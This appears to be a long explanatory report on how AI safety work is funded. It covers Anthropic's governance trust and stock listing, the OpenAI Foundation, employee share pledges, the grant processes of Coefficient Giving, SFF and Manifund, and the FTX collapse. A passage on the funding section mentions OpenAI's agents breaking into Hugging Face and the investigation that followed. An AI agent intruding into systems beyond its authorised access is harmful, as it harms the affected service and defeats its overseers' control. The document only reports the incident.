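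Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors lost their seats, Altman stayed, and prominent safety researchers later left. They count only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI, and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to show that guardians usually fail, and the first two had different weaknesses. Ben & Jerry's directors had no power over the parent company, while OpenAI's had plenty of formal power but had not won over the staff before using it.

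Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because investors could end the trust, which he expected to keep the trustees from going too far. If he was right, this power also limits what the trust can do for safety, because trustees who give way whenever investors seriously object will not protect a research budget that investors seriously want to cut.

Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research. They may be very good at spotting a conflict of interest or a reckless acquisition, but deciding whether a company can safely drop a line of interpretability work takes technical knowledge. They would have to get that knowledge from others, most likely Anthropic's own staff. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, so its lack of expertise will matter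 more with time.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The biggest change in governance came with the new share classes, which removed the power of the investors who had funded Anthropic's growth to end the trust on their own and gave the founders a lasting majority of the general vote. Investors now have less power to pressure the founders, but the trust depends more on the founders' goodwill.

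Listing also made it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. Without a listing, they would need 2% of the shares, which would cost $20 billion at a company worth $1 trillion. Now they need only $2 million of stock, and a group can pool its shares to reach that amount. Safety campaigners and disappointed investors could both bring a case, but they would still have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a decision that no sensible person would approve.

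*Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its directors. This status exempts Anthropic from certain board independence rules that usually protect public shareholders. The draft prospectus that Reuters saw also warned investors that the company might make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. Shareholders who buy after that warning will find it hard to claim they were misled.

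Investors can still pressure Anthropic without votes because it needs their money. The company has raised $141 billion and still has most of it, by Mowshowitz's count, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But he expects it to need even more computing power than it has already committed to buy. Google can also make $30 billion of its investment depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo's account of the exhibits. If Anthropic were about to miss such a target, its managers would have a strong reason to move chips from long-term research to paying customers, which would not require a vote by the trustees.

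Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that some investors would pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public benefit status. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day to nearer $1 trillion by late November. AI shares in general were falling at the time, so the drop is not evidence of how investors viewed the trust.

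The fall does affect the employees, whose votes could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust. Many joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and they lose their Class E voting stock if they leave for a competitor. But those who own shares can now see every day what a cautious decision might cost them. In 2023 OpenAI's employees also had a financial stake in their company, and almost all sided with the chief executive against the board.

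## Donations that come from AI company shares

The shares that give Anthropic's employees a reason to resist costly caution may also pay for AI safety research outside the company. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to donate large amounts of stock, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). If they gave away 10% of that each year, or $37 billion, and 5% of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, the same amount that the funders in Manifund's digest expect to give in 2026.

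Very little of this money has reached researchers so far. Most of it is still in shares whose price keeps changing, and many donors have not decided which causes to support.

### From a share to a grant

Suppose an engineer at an AI company receives part of her pay in shares. Before the company lists on a stock exchange, she can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. After the listing, a lock-up agreement stops her from selling or giving away most of her shares for several months, so that a rush of sellers does not push down the price.

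When the lock-up ends, she can sell shares and donate the cash, or donate the shares themselves. American tax law favours donating the shares, because neither she nor the charity then pays tax on their increase in value, and she can deduct their market price from her taxable income, within limits.

If she has not yet chosen a charity, she can give the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets her take the tax deduction now and recommend grants later. The law sets no deadline for those grants, but a private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year. In either case, somebody has to find a research group, check its plans and agree on a budget before any researcher gets paid.

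The engineer can cancel the donation at any time before she transfers the shares. After that she cannot take them back, but she can still choose a different cause. If she planned to fund an interpretability group and then decides that malaria nets would do more good, she can fund the nets instead and still keep her promise to give, but the group that was counting on her gets nothing.

### The OpenAI Foundation

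The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so it does not depend on employees keeping their promises. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140 billion of this was equity, and the rest was rights to further shares. The Foundation began 2025 with roughly $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants that year.

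A private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it can give more slowly. It cannot sell its OpenAI shares on a stock exchange because the company is not publicly listed.

In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for helping society cope with the dangers of more capable AI. Its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, he said this money would go to life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. He did not say when the $25 billion would be spent or how much would go to each of its two purposes.

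By late September the Foundation had approved most of the $1 billion but paid out much less, according to figures that Manifund reproduces from the news site Inside Philanthropy.

| Stage | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged, with no deadline | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
| Planned for the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | All programmes |
| Announced by late September 2026 | $815 million | Seven commitments across all programmes |
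| Approved in grant agreements | Over $750 million | All programmes |
| Paid | Nearly $200 million | All programmes |

The Foundation counts approved agreements towards its $1 billion target, so it could meet the target in March 2027 while still owing most of the money. This is normal for multi-year grants, but a research group can pay salaries only with money it has received.

AI model safety is one of several subjects within AI resilience. Taylor said it covers independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on how to prevent or detect safety problems. He did not give a funding figure for it. By 1 November, the Foundation had not named the recipients of the AI resilience grants, worth at least $130 million, that it was finalising in June.

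The Foundation has been much more open about its other programmes. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described some of the projects. Two weeks later, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 local nonprofits that would share $50 million. Outsiders cannot tell whether the resilience grants are late, unsigned or simply unannounced.

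Besides AI safety research, the programme now funds work on cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and defences against biological threats. If the Foundation divided $130 million equally among these three subjects and model safety, each would get about $33 million. That is less than Coefficient Giving awarded in a single grant in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Manifund's table lists $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, but that estimate covers all of AI resilience, so the amount for model safety is probably much smaller.

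A shortage of staff may explain part of the delay. By November, the Foundation had publicly named only three members of its AI resilience team, including its head, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. It was still recruiting a programme officer for model safety, and researchers had no way to apply for a grant. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, has been on the Foundation's board since September.

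### Anthropic's three sources of donations

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Donations could come from a fund that the company owns, from employees whose gifts it matches, and from the seven founders. The table values each source at the offering price. Its figures for employees and the company's match are TechCrunch estimates reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), adjusted from $95 a share to $83.

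| Source | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares but owns the Fund | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Final once a charity or donor-advised fund owns the shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | About $46 billion | Written terms in a company plan | Depends on employees' gifts |
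| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity, but Anthropic's prospectus describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Their lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though it may end early after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and some shares may be released after about 180 days. Nonprofits therefore have less reason to rely on these pledges than on any other sum in the table, even though the pledges are the largest.

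About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer employees. Canelakes reports that most shareholders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which could end early, after the results for the first quarter of 2027. Employees may then put their shares into donor-advised funds, which could hold them for years.

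The match gives employees unusual influence over which causes receive money. A long-serving employee who gives $1 million in shares to a safety nonprofit can bring it $4 million, with other shareholders bearing the cost of the extra $3 million. Weinberg pointed to this cost in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* after Anthropic reported a large non-cash expense to prospective investors.

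Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October and put 846.8 million shares into it, 5% of the company as of 30 June. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share, when Anthropic would be worth about $2.25 trillion. With the extra 2%, the Fund would hold about $158 billion in shares, more than double the $75 billion that 5% is worth at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A fall in the share price would lower the Fund's value but would not remove any shares from it.

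The Fund is a limited liability company, not a charity. A charity must use its assets for charitable purposes, but the owner of an ordinary company can usually change what that company does. Anthropic explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this form so that it could move between different kinds of giving. It has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, and has promised to publish more about how the Fund will be run. Until it does, the Fund is best understood as money that Anthropic has set aside rather than given away.

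### How much is meant for AI safety

Neither Anthropic nor its founders have said what share of these donations will go to AI safety. The announcement suggests that safety research is not the Fund's main purpose. Anthropic wrote that it does safety and interpretability research inside the company because this work has commercial as well as public value. The possible uses it mentioned for the Fund include large gifts to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic did not rule out grants to independent safety researchers, but it did not mention them either.

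Anthropic's recent corporate gifts have also gone mainly to other causes. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that money pays for political advocacy, not research.

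Employees are more likely to fund AI safety. At $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matches. If every pledged share was matched with either three shares or one, about $15 billion of the pledges must have come from people with the three-to-one match. These are the longer-serving staff, and most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. At the offering price, the pledges and matches together would be worth about $66 billion. If donors directed a tenth of that to AI safety, the field would get $6.6 billion, more than three times what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. Nobody has published a breakdown by cause, so the true fraction could be much higher or lower.

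The founders' interests are also broader than AI. In KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Jared Kaplan, one of the seven, recalled that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed on a car journey how to work out which charitable causes do the most good. Donors who think this way have often funded global health and animal welfare alongside AI safety. They may also decide that AI safety needs their money less once their colleagues start giving to it.

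### What a fall in the share price does to a nonprofit

An imaginary nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities wants to employ 30 people for three years. Each person costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, so the nonprofit needs $15 million a year. An Anthropic shareholder sets aside enough shares to pay for all three years when the company is worth $1.5 trillion. The table shows how the nonprofit's plan and a fund that owns 5% of the company are affected if the company's value falls to $1 trillion before anybody sells the shares.

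| | Company worth $1.5 trillion | Company worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the company | $75 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly grants if the fund gives away 10% of its stake | $7.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Shares set aside for the nonprofit | $45 million | $30 million |
| How long they pay for 30 people | 3 years | 2 years |
| How many people they pay for over 3 years | 30 | 20 |

The fund can still make very large grants after losing $25 billion, but the nonprofit has to dismiss ten people or close a year early. If the shares fall after the nonprofit has sold a third of them to pay for the first year, the remaining $30 million becomes $20 million, which lasts another 16 months. A study that needed three years of measurements would end eight months early.

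The share price is so volatile that a fall of a third is plausible. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a drop of more than a fifth. A fall of a third would hurt the nonprofit more than a rise of the same size would help it, because good researchers take time to find and train, while a shortfall may force it to dismiss people who took years to recruit.

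The donor can protect the nonprofit from a fall in the share price by promising a sum in dollars. If the company's value drops from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion, the donor must sell 50% more shares to keep the promise, which someone with billions in stock can easily afford. A charity that receives shares can get similar protection by selling them immediately. Neither method works well during a lock-up, when the donor cannot sell and the charity has no shares. A nonprofit that expects a gift from an Anthropic employee in spring 2027 would be wise to delay hiring until the gift arrives, even though the dangers it wants to study may arrive sooner.

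A fall in AI shares would make all donors whose wealth comes from them poorer at once, so a nonprofit cannot protect itself simply by having several such donors. AI safety groups have already lost one major donor whose wealth depended on a single company, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. TNW warns that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing grew stronger. This would be true after a serious AI accident that frightened investors. The warning is less convincing for the falls of autumn 2026, when investors were also worried about financing and returns on AI spending, neither of which makes a model more dangerous.

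### Conflicts of interest

A safety group that owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest, because doing its job well can lower the value of those shares. If the imaginary nonprofit still held $45 million in Anthropic shares and published a report that lowered their price by 10%, it would lose $4.5 million, almost four months of its budget. Few reports would move the price that much, and the nonprofit could end the conflict by selling its shares.

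The hope of a future gift is a harder problem because the recipient has nothing to sell or disclose. A group that expects half of next year's income from Anthropic's employees has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, even if no donor has asked it to. Its staff may also avoid projects that would embarrass the company, and outsiders would never learn of those projects.

The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger financial conflict. It plans to fund independent tests of AI models, yet every 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $1.7 billion, roughly 13 times the value of the resilience grants it described in June. A research group that took the Foundation's money to test OpenAI's models would in effect be funded by the company's controlling shareholder.

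Some of the field's established donors are also Anthropic investors. Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which according to Manifund is now called Macroscopic. These investors may since have sold or given away some of their shares, but a nonprofit that turns down donations from Anthropic's employees and applies to these funders instead may still depend partly on people who backed Anthropic.

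Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, argues that philanthropy has a role because it can act faster than governments and because "you don't necessarily want" AI companies "regulating themselves". He can point to the investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on it with two METR researchers. Coefficient Giving's grant of almost $37 million helped make such work possible. But most of Coefficient Giving's money came from Facebook shares, so the example supports outside funding in general more than it supports funding from people who own shares in the company under investigation.

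Berger also said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and one of Coefficient Giving's policies supports this. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity, and in October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, would by default donate the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. If one of those companies benefits from a law that Coefficient Giving's grantees campaigned for, the profit will buy malaria nets. The policy removes Coefficient Giving's own financial interest in these investments, but Coefficient Giving also advises other wealthy donors, whose interests remain, and it is expanding that work.

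A safety group can also make a reasonable case for accepting employees' money. Hundreds of employees giving separately are less able to punish the group for a critical report than a company with one grants budget, and donors cannot take back shares the charity has sold. Some employees may want outsiders to examine their employer more closely than it examines itself. The case is weaker when a few founders supply most of the money, because they run the company and can decide each year whether to give again.

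The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister organisation, avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. More than a dozen donors in several countries fund it, and none dominates. Manifund's account of the rule does not mention outside investors, so someone who owns AI shares but has never worked for an AI company might still be able to donate.

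Astralis had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. That total would be less than a thousandth of what the founders alone have pledged, valuing their shares at the offering price. An organisation that follows Astralis's example can publish findings against any AI company without upsetting a donor who works there, but it has to raise money from far fewer people.

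## Grants from philanthropic funders

Most large donors to AI safety let someone else choose the projects. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna rely mainly on the staff of Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn uses a panel of part-time evaluators, and a computer program combines their opinions. Donors on Manifund can give a budget to someone they trust, who then decides which grants to make. This method is called regranting. A research group may wait from a few days to five months for an answer, depending on its funder's method.

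### Investigation by a programme officer

A programme officer at Coefficient Giving usually looks for projects to fund instead of waiting for applications. The officer studies a field, identifies useful work that nobody is doing, and approaches a group that could do it or recruits someone to start a new one. They discuss a plan and a budget, and the officer may encourage the group to ask for more money than it had planned. The officer then checks the group's record and recommends an amount. For a typical grant, Coefficient Giving now requires active approval from only one other person.

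The simpler procedure can be fast. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wanted to set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after first talking to him. Its open calls for applications are slower. Manifund lists two, for work such as training programmes and events, in which Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months.

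Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives two reasons for speeding up. One is that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, given how fast AI systems have improved and AI companies' revenue has grown. The other is that new donors may soon enter the field. Research groups need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. Groups that have grown by the time new donors arrive will also be better able to use their gifts.

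The second reason depends on future gifts from other donors, which may not come. If a group doubled its staff in 2026 because it expected gifts from Anthropic employees in 2028, but the employees chose other causes, Coefficient Giving would have to keep paying for the larger group or let it shrink.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams, so a budget of $1 billion comes to about $23 million per person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away tens of millions of dollars with the help of a dozen part-time evaluators, which suggests that grants can be made with much less staff time. But those evaluators choose among groups that have already applied. Designing a new organisation and finding someone to run it takes longer, and Coefficient Giving is doing more of this, so its shortage of staff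 time is real but partly a result of its method. Its Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, offers founders of AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

This method tends to miss good groups that no programme officer knows or has time to investigate. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether Coefficient Giving rejected an unfunded group or never looked at it.

### Several evaluators and an algorithm

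The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The steps below follow the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its rules for applicants.

1. An applicant asks for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant from one of about 40 people who each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Receiving one guarantees that the applicant is eligible for the main round.
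2. Each evaluator draws a curve for each application, estimating how much good every extra dollar would do.
3. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to decide how much money each will direct.
5. Software simulates the evaluators taking turns. On each turn, an evaluator gives a small sum to the applicant that he or she thinks would use it best, taking into account what the others have already given.
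6. The funder makes final adjustments.

Two hypothetical evaluators each direct $300,000 in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much good each expects from an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability lab | 10, 8, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Testing group | 7, 5, 3 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Theory project | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 2 |

A goes first and chooses the interpretability lab, which A values at 10. B chooses the theory project, which B values at 9. They make the same choices on their second turns, at values of 8 and 7. A values a third $100,000 for the lab at only 6, so A chooses the testing group, at 7. B values a third payment to the theory project at 2, a second payment to the testing group at 3 and a third payment to the lab at 4, so B chooses the lab. The lab ends up with $300,000, the theory project with $200,000 and the testing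 group with $100,000.

If the software had instead averaged the two evaluators' scores, the testing group would have received $200,000 and the theory project only $100,000. Having evaluators take turns helps a project that one of them loves and another considers worthless. In the 2025 round, for example, the fund recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, and almost all of it came from three evaluators on one of the round's three panels. The fund also adds a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's scores, which gives some weight to projects with broad but milder support.

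The curves are easy to get wrong. In the simplest kind, the value of an extra dollar falls in a straight line:

v(x) = v₀(1 − x/C)

Here v₀ is the value of the first dollar, x is the amount already given, and C is the amount beyond which more money would be useless. If an evaluator sets a group's C at $200,000, the last dollars before that point look almost worthless, so the group will probably get less than $200,000. If the group convinces the evaluator that it could use $400,000, the 200,000th dollar looks half as valuable as the first. Applicants therefore have a reason to present bigger plans than they need.

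*SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the 2026 evaluators, describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after the critic disagreed. Another evaluator, who may have been that colleague, replied that the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the critique.

### The disputed 2026 round

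Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. The critic complained that a group's needs can change in five months, and that some projects cannot start without money. The fund had told evaluators that the required work would take only 30 hours, but it took the critic far longer, and the applications were so long that the critic did not read any of them in full. Staff replied that they had received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, and had required each evaluator to form an opinion on only 50. They also said that applicants had received more than $8 million in Speculation Grants in April and May, which partly answers the complaint about speed.

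A more serious dispute was over who had the final say. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, claims the right to refuse to arrange a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good. It asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC initially told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), that was a miscommunication caused by confusion within SFC, and the panel's opinions were not binding.

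Four of the nine organisations agreed to be named. Three of the four (FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received funding recommendations in the 2025 round, so they were advising on grants from a fund that also supports them, and possibly on competitors' proposals. SFC does not tell applicants or evaluators what each organisation thought of a proposal. This lets the organisations speak freely, but a rejected applicant cannot find out whether a competitor opposed its proposal.

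Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, admitted that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC also refused to arrange some grants that evaluators had recommended. It says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI.

On 3 October the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, three days after publishing it. It cited public statements he had made that it considered contrary to its values, and did not mention his research. Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. Researchers who hire people because of a published recommendation therefore risk not receiving the money.

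The amounts were also hard to predict. The fund had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in the main round but recommended $63 million across 115 grants. It had expected one panel to direct $2 million to $4 million, but that panel directed $31 million. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform with a similar method, aims to shorten the wait by running a round every month.

### Regranting

Manifund gives each regrantor a starting budget, often about $100,000. The regrantor finds a project, decides how much to give, and explains the decision publicly. Manifund handles the payment. Regrantors who make promising grants can receive more money. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million.

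Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. No professional can know every promising researcher, but someone working in the field may know two or three whom the large funders have missed. A foundation also has to hire and train staff before it can make more grants, while Manifund can add regrantors.

Manifund's best example of regranting is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation. Manifund calculates that if the money had bought shares, they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regranting. This is good evidence that regrantors can spot a group early, but it does not show how much the money improved AI safety. The calculation relies on a later grant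 to Resolution, which reflects what a funder hopes the organisation will achieve. Timaeus might also have found money elsewhere, and Manifund chose the example from among its most successful grants.

Regrantors often fund people they know, which helps them find good projects but can also lead them to make bad grants. In 2023, three Manifund regrantors gave a total of $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming. Two of the three, Tristan Hume and Evan Hubinger, worked at Anthropic, whose models Apollo later tested. Manifund publishes its grants, so outsiders can look for such connections.

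The table compares the three methods. Each average is the funder's published total divided by its number of grants. The last average includes Manifund projects that had no regrantor.

| | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Manifund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A programme officer and usually one approver | Evaluators, the funders and SFC | One regrantor |
| Average grant | $1.7 million (2025) | $550,000 (2026) | $42,000 (2026) |
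| Time to a decision | 12 days to six weeks in two recent cases, up to three months for open calls | About five months, less for Speculation Grants | Sometimes days |
| Typical mistake | Overlooking groups its staff do not know | Misrepresenting what evaluators think | Favouring the regrantor's acquaintances |

### Resolution's one funder and FAR.AI's five

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, announced in July 2026, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment. Coefficient Giving promised $160 million, of which $108 million is a base amount and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

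The base amount alone is much more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for 114 organisations in its main 2026 round. If each employee cost $1 million a year, including computing, the base amount would fund 36 people for three years. Resolution can therefore pay salaries well above those at most nonprofits and universities, although it does not try to match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

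Making part of the grant conditional protects Coefficient Giving from paying for staff who never arrive or chips that nobody needs. The conditions concern Resolution's size rather than its findings, which is sensible because Resolution should not lose money if it finds and reports that alignment is harder than people hope.

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution plans to raise money from several sources once it has shown that its approach works. If the approach fails, Resolution may struggle to attract other funders, even if the failure teaches the field something important. It would then depend on Coefficient Giving's willingness to pay for useful negative results.

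FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems fail and how to make them more robust, has taken the opposite approach. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its main supporters in 2025 were:

- Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University
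- the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, supports

FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. It argued that having several funders would help it keep its independence and survive changes in funders' priorities.

Having five funders protects a nonprofit less if one of them provides nearly all the money. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each party's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives an "effective number" of funders. Five equal funders have an effective number of 5, but if one gives 80% and the others give 5% each, the squares add up to 0.65 and the effective number is about 1.5. FAR.AI did not say how much each funder gave, but the $919,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 was about 3% of $30 million.

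Most of that recommendation, $719,000, was a matching pledge, which FAR.AI could claim only by raising money from others. The fund designed these pledges partly to make nonprofits less dependent on it. They are useful if other donors are available, but they may leave a group short of money if few others want to fund its work.

Grantees with several funders also have to look constantly for new ones to replace those that stop giving. By November 2026 the AI Safety Fund appeared to be winding down, and Schmidt Sciences had no open call for AI safety proposals.

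### What happened to FTX's grantees

The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed the risk of depending on one donor. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and several colleagues had set up the Future Fund that February to pay for work on AI safety, biosecurity and other long-term problems. Within months the fund had committed more than $130 million, partly through a large regranting programme. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's entire team resigned and warned that the fund would probably not be able to honour many of its grants.

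Grantees lost money they had been promised. Some had already hired staff, and researchers who had left other jobs to take up grants had no income. Those who had been paid also risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law can require repayment of gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed, because its creditors received nothing in exchange.

Suppose the Future Fund had promised a research group $1 million and paid $600,000 before FTX went bankrupt, and the group had spent $400,000 of that. The group loses the unpaid $400,000, and FTX's creditors may demand the return of the $600,000 when the group has only $200,000 left. A grant can therefore leave its recipient worse off than if it had never received one. A second funder could replace the missing payments, but the group would need a reserve or a legal settlement to deal with the creditors' claim.

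Effective Ventures, which ran several charities in the effective altruism movement, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In 2023, FTX's lawyers went to court to obtain records of $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety.

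Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from groups that had lost FTX funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered emergency grants. Their support helped some projects continue, but the field became more dependent on the remaining funders.

FTX was an unusual donor because it collapsed within days and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. If Moskovitz lost half his fortune in an ordinary stock-market fall, grantees would not normally have to repay money they had already received, but they could lose future grants. Coefficient Giving supports many more AI safety groups than FTX did.

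### When one funder dominates

On Manifund's figures, the effective number of AI safety funders was slightly under 2 in 2025 and will be about 3 in 2026. The increase comes mostly from the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, whose 2026 totals are uncertain. Even 3 overstates how independent the funders are. Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round and contributing to Lightcone Commons.

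A fall in AI shares could also hurt Moskovitz and Tallinn at the same time, since both invested in Anthropic. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, asked people familiar with AI safety funding how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, but would have guessed higher. Another thought money might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would advance more slowly. But companies would still run the models they had already built, and someone would still need to test them.

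A dominant funder has advantages. It can make a grant as large as Resolution's without spending a year assembling a group of donors. It can see that nobody is working on a problem and pay someone to start. It can also support a group long enough to learn whether its work is good. For example, Coefficient Giving has promised Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years.

The danger is that one organisation's opinions become the field's. Researchers who need its money will describe their work in terms it likes, and may drop projects it dislikes. In 2024, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, the largest funder, decided to stop funding several subjects, including whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Work on that question continued because other funders disagreed. Longview and Macroscopic have since supported Eleos AI, which studies it. Eleos's founder, Rob Long,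 had received $7,200 from a Manifund regrantor in 2023, when he was unsure whether to ask for money at all.

A dominant funder also changes the effect of other donors' grants. Suppose a nonprofit needs $5 million and Coefficient Giving will pay whatever others do not. If Tallinn gives $1 million, Coefficient Giving pays $4 million, and the nonprofit still has $5 million. Tallinn has in effect given $1 million to whatever Coefficient Giving funds next. *SFF is very suboptimal* criticises SFF's evaluators for not considering this enough. A smaller funder has an independent effect only if it supports work that the largest one will not.

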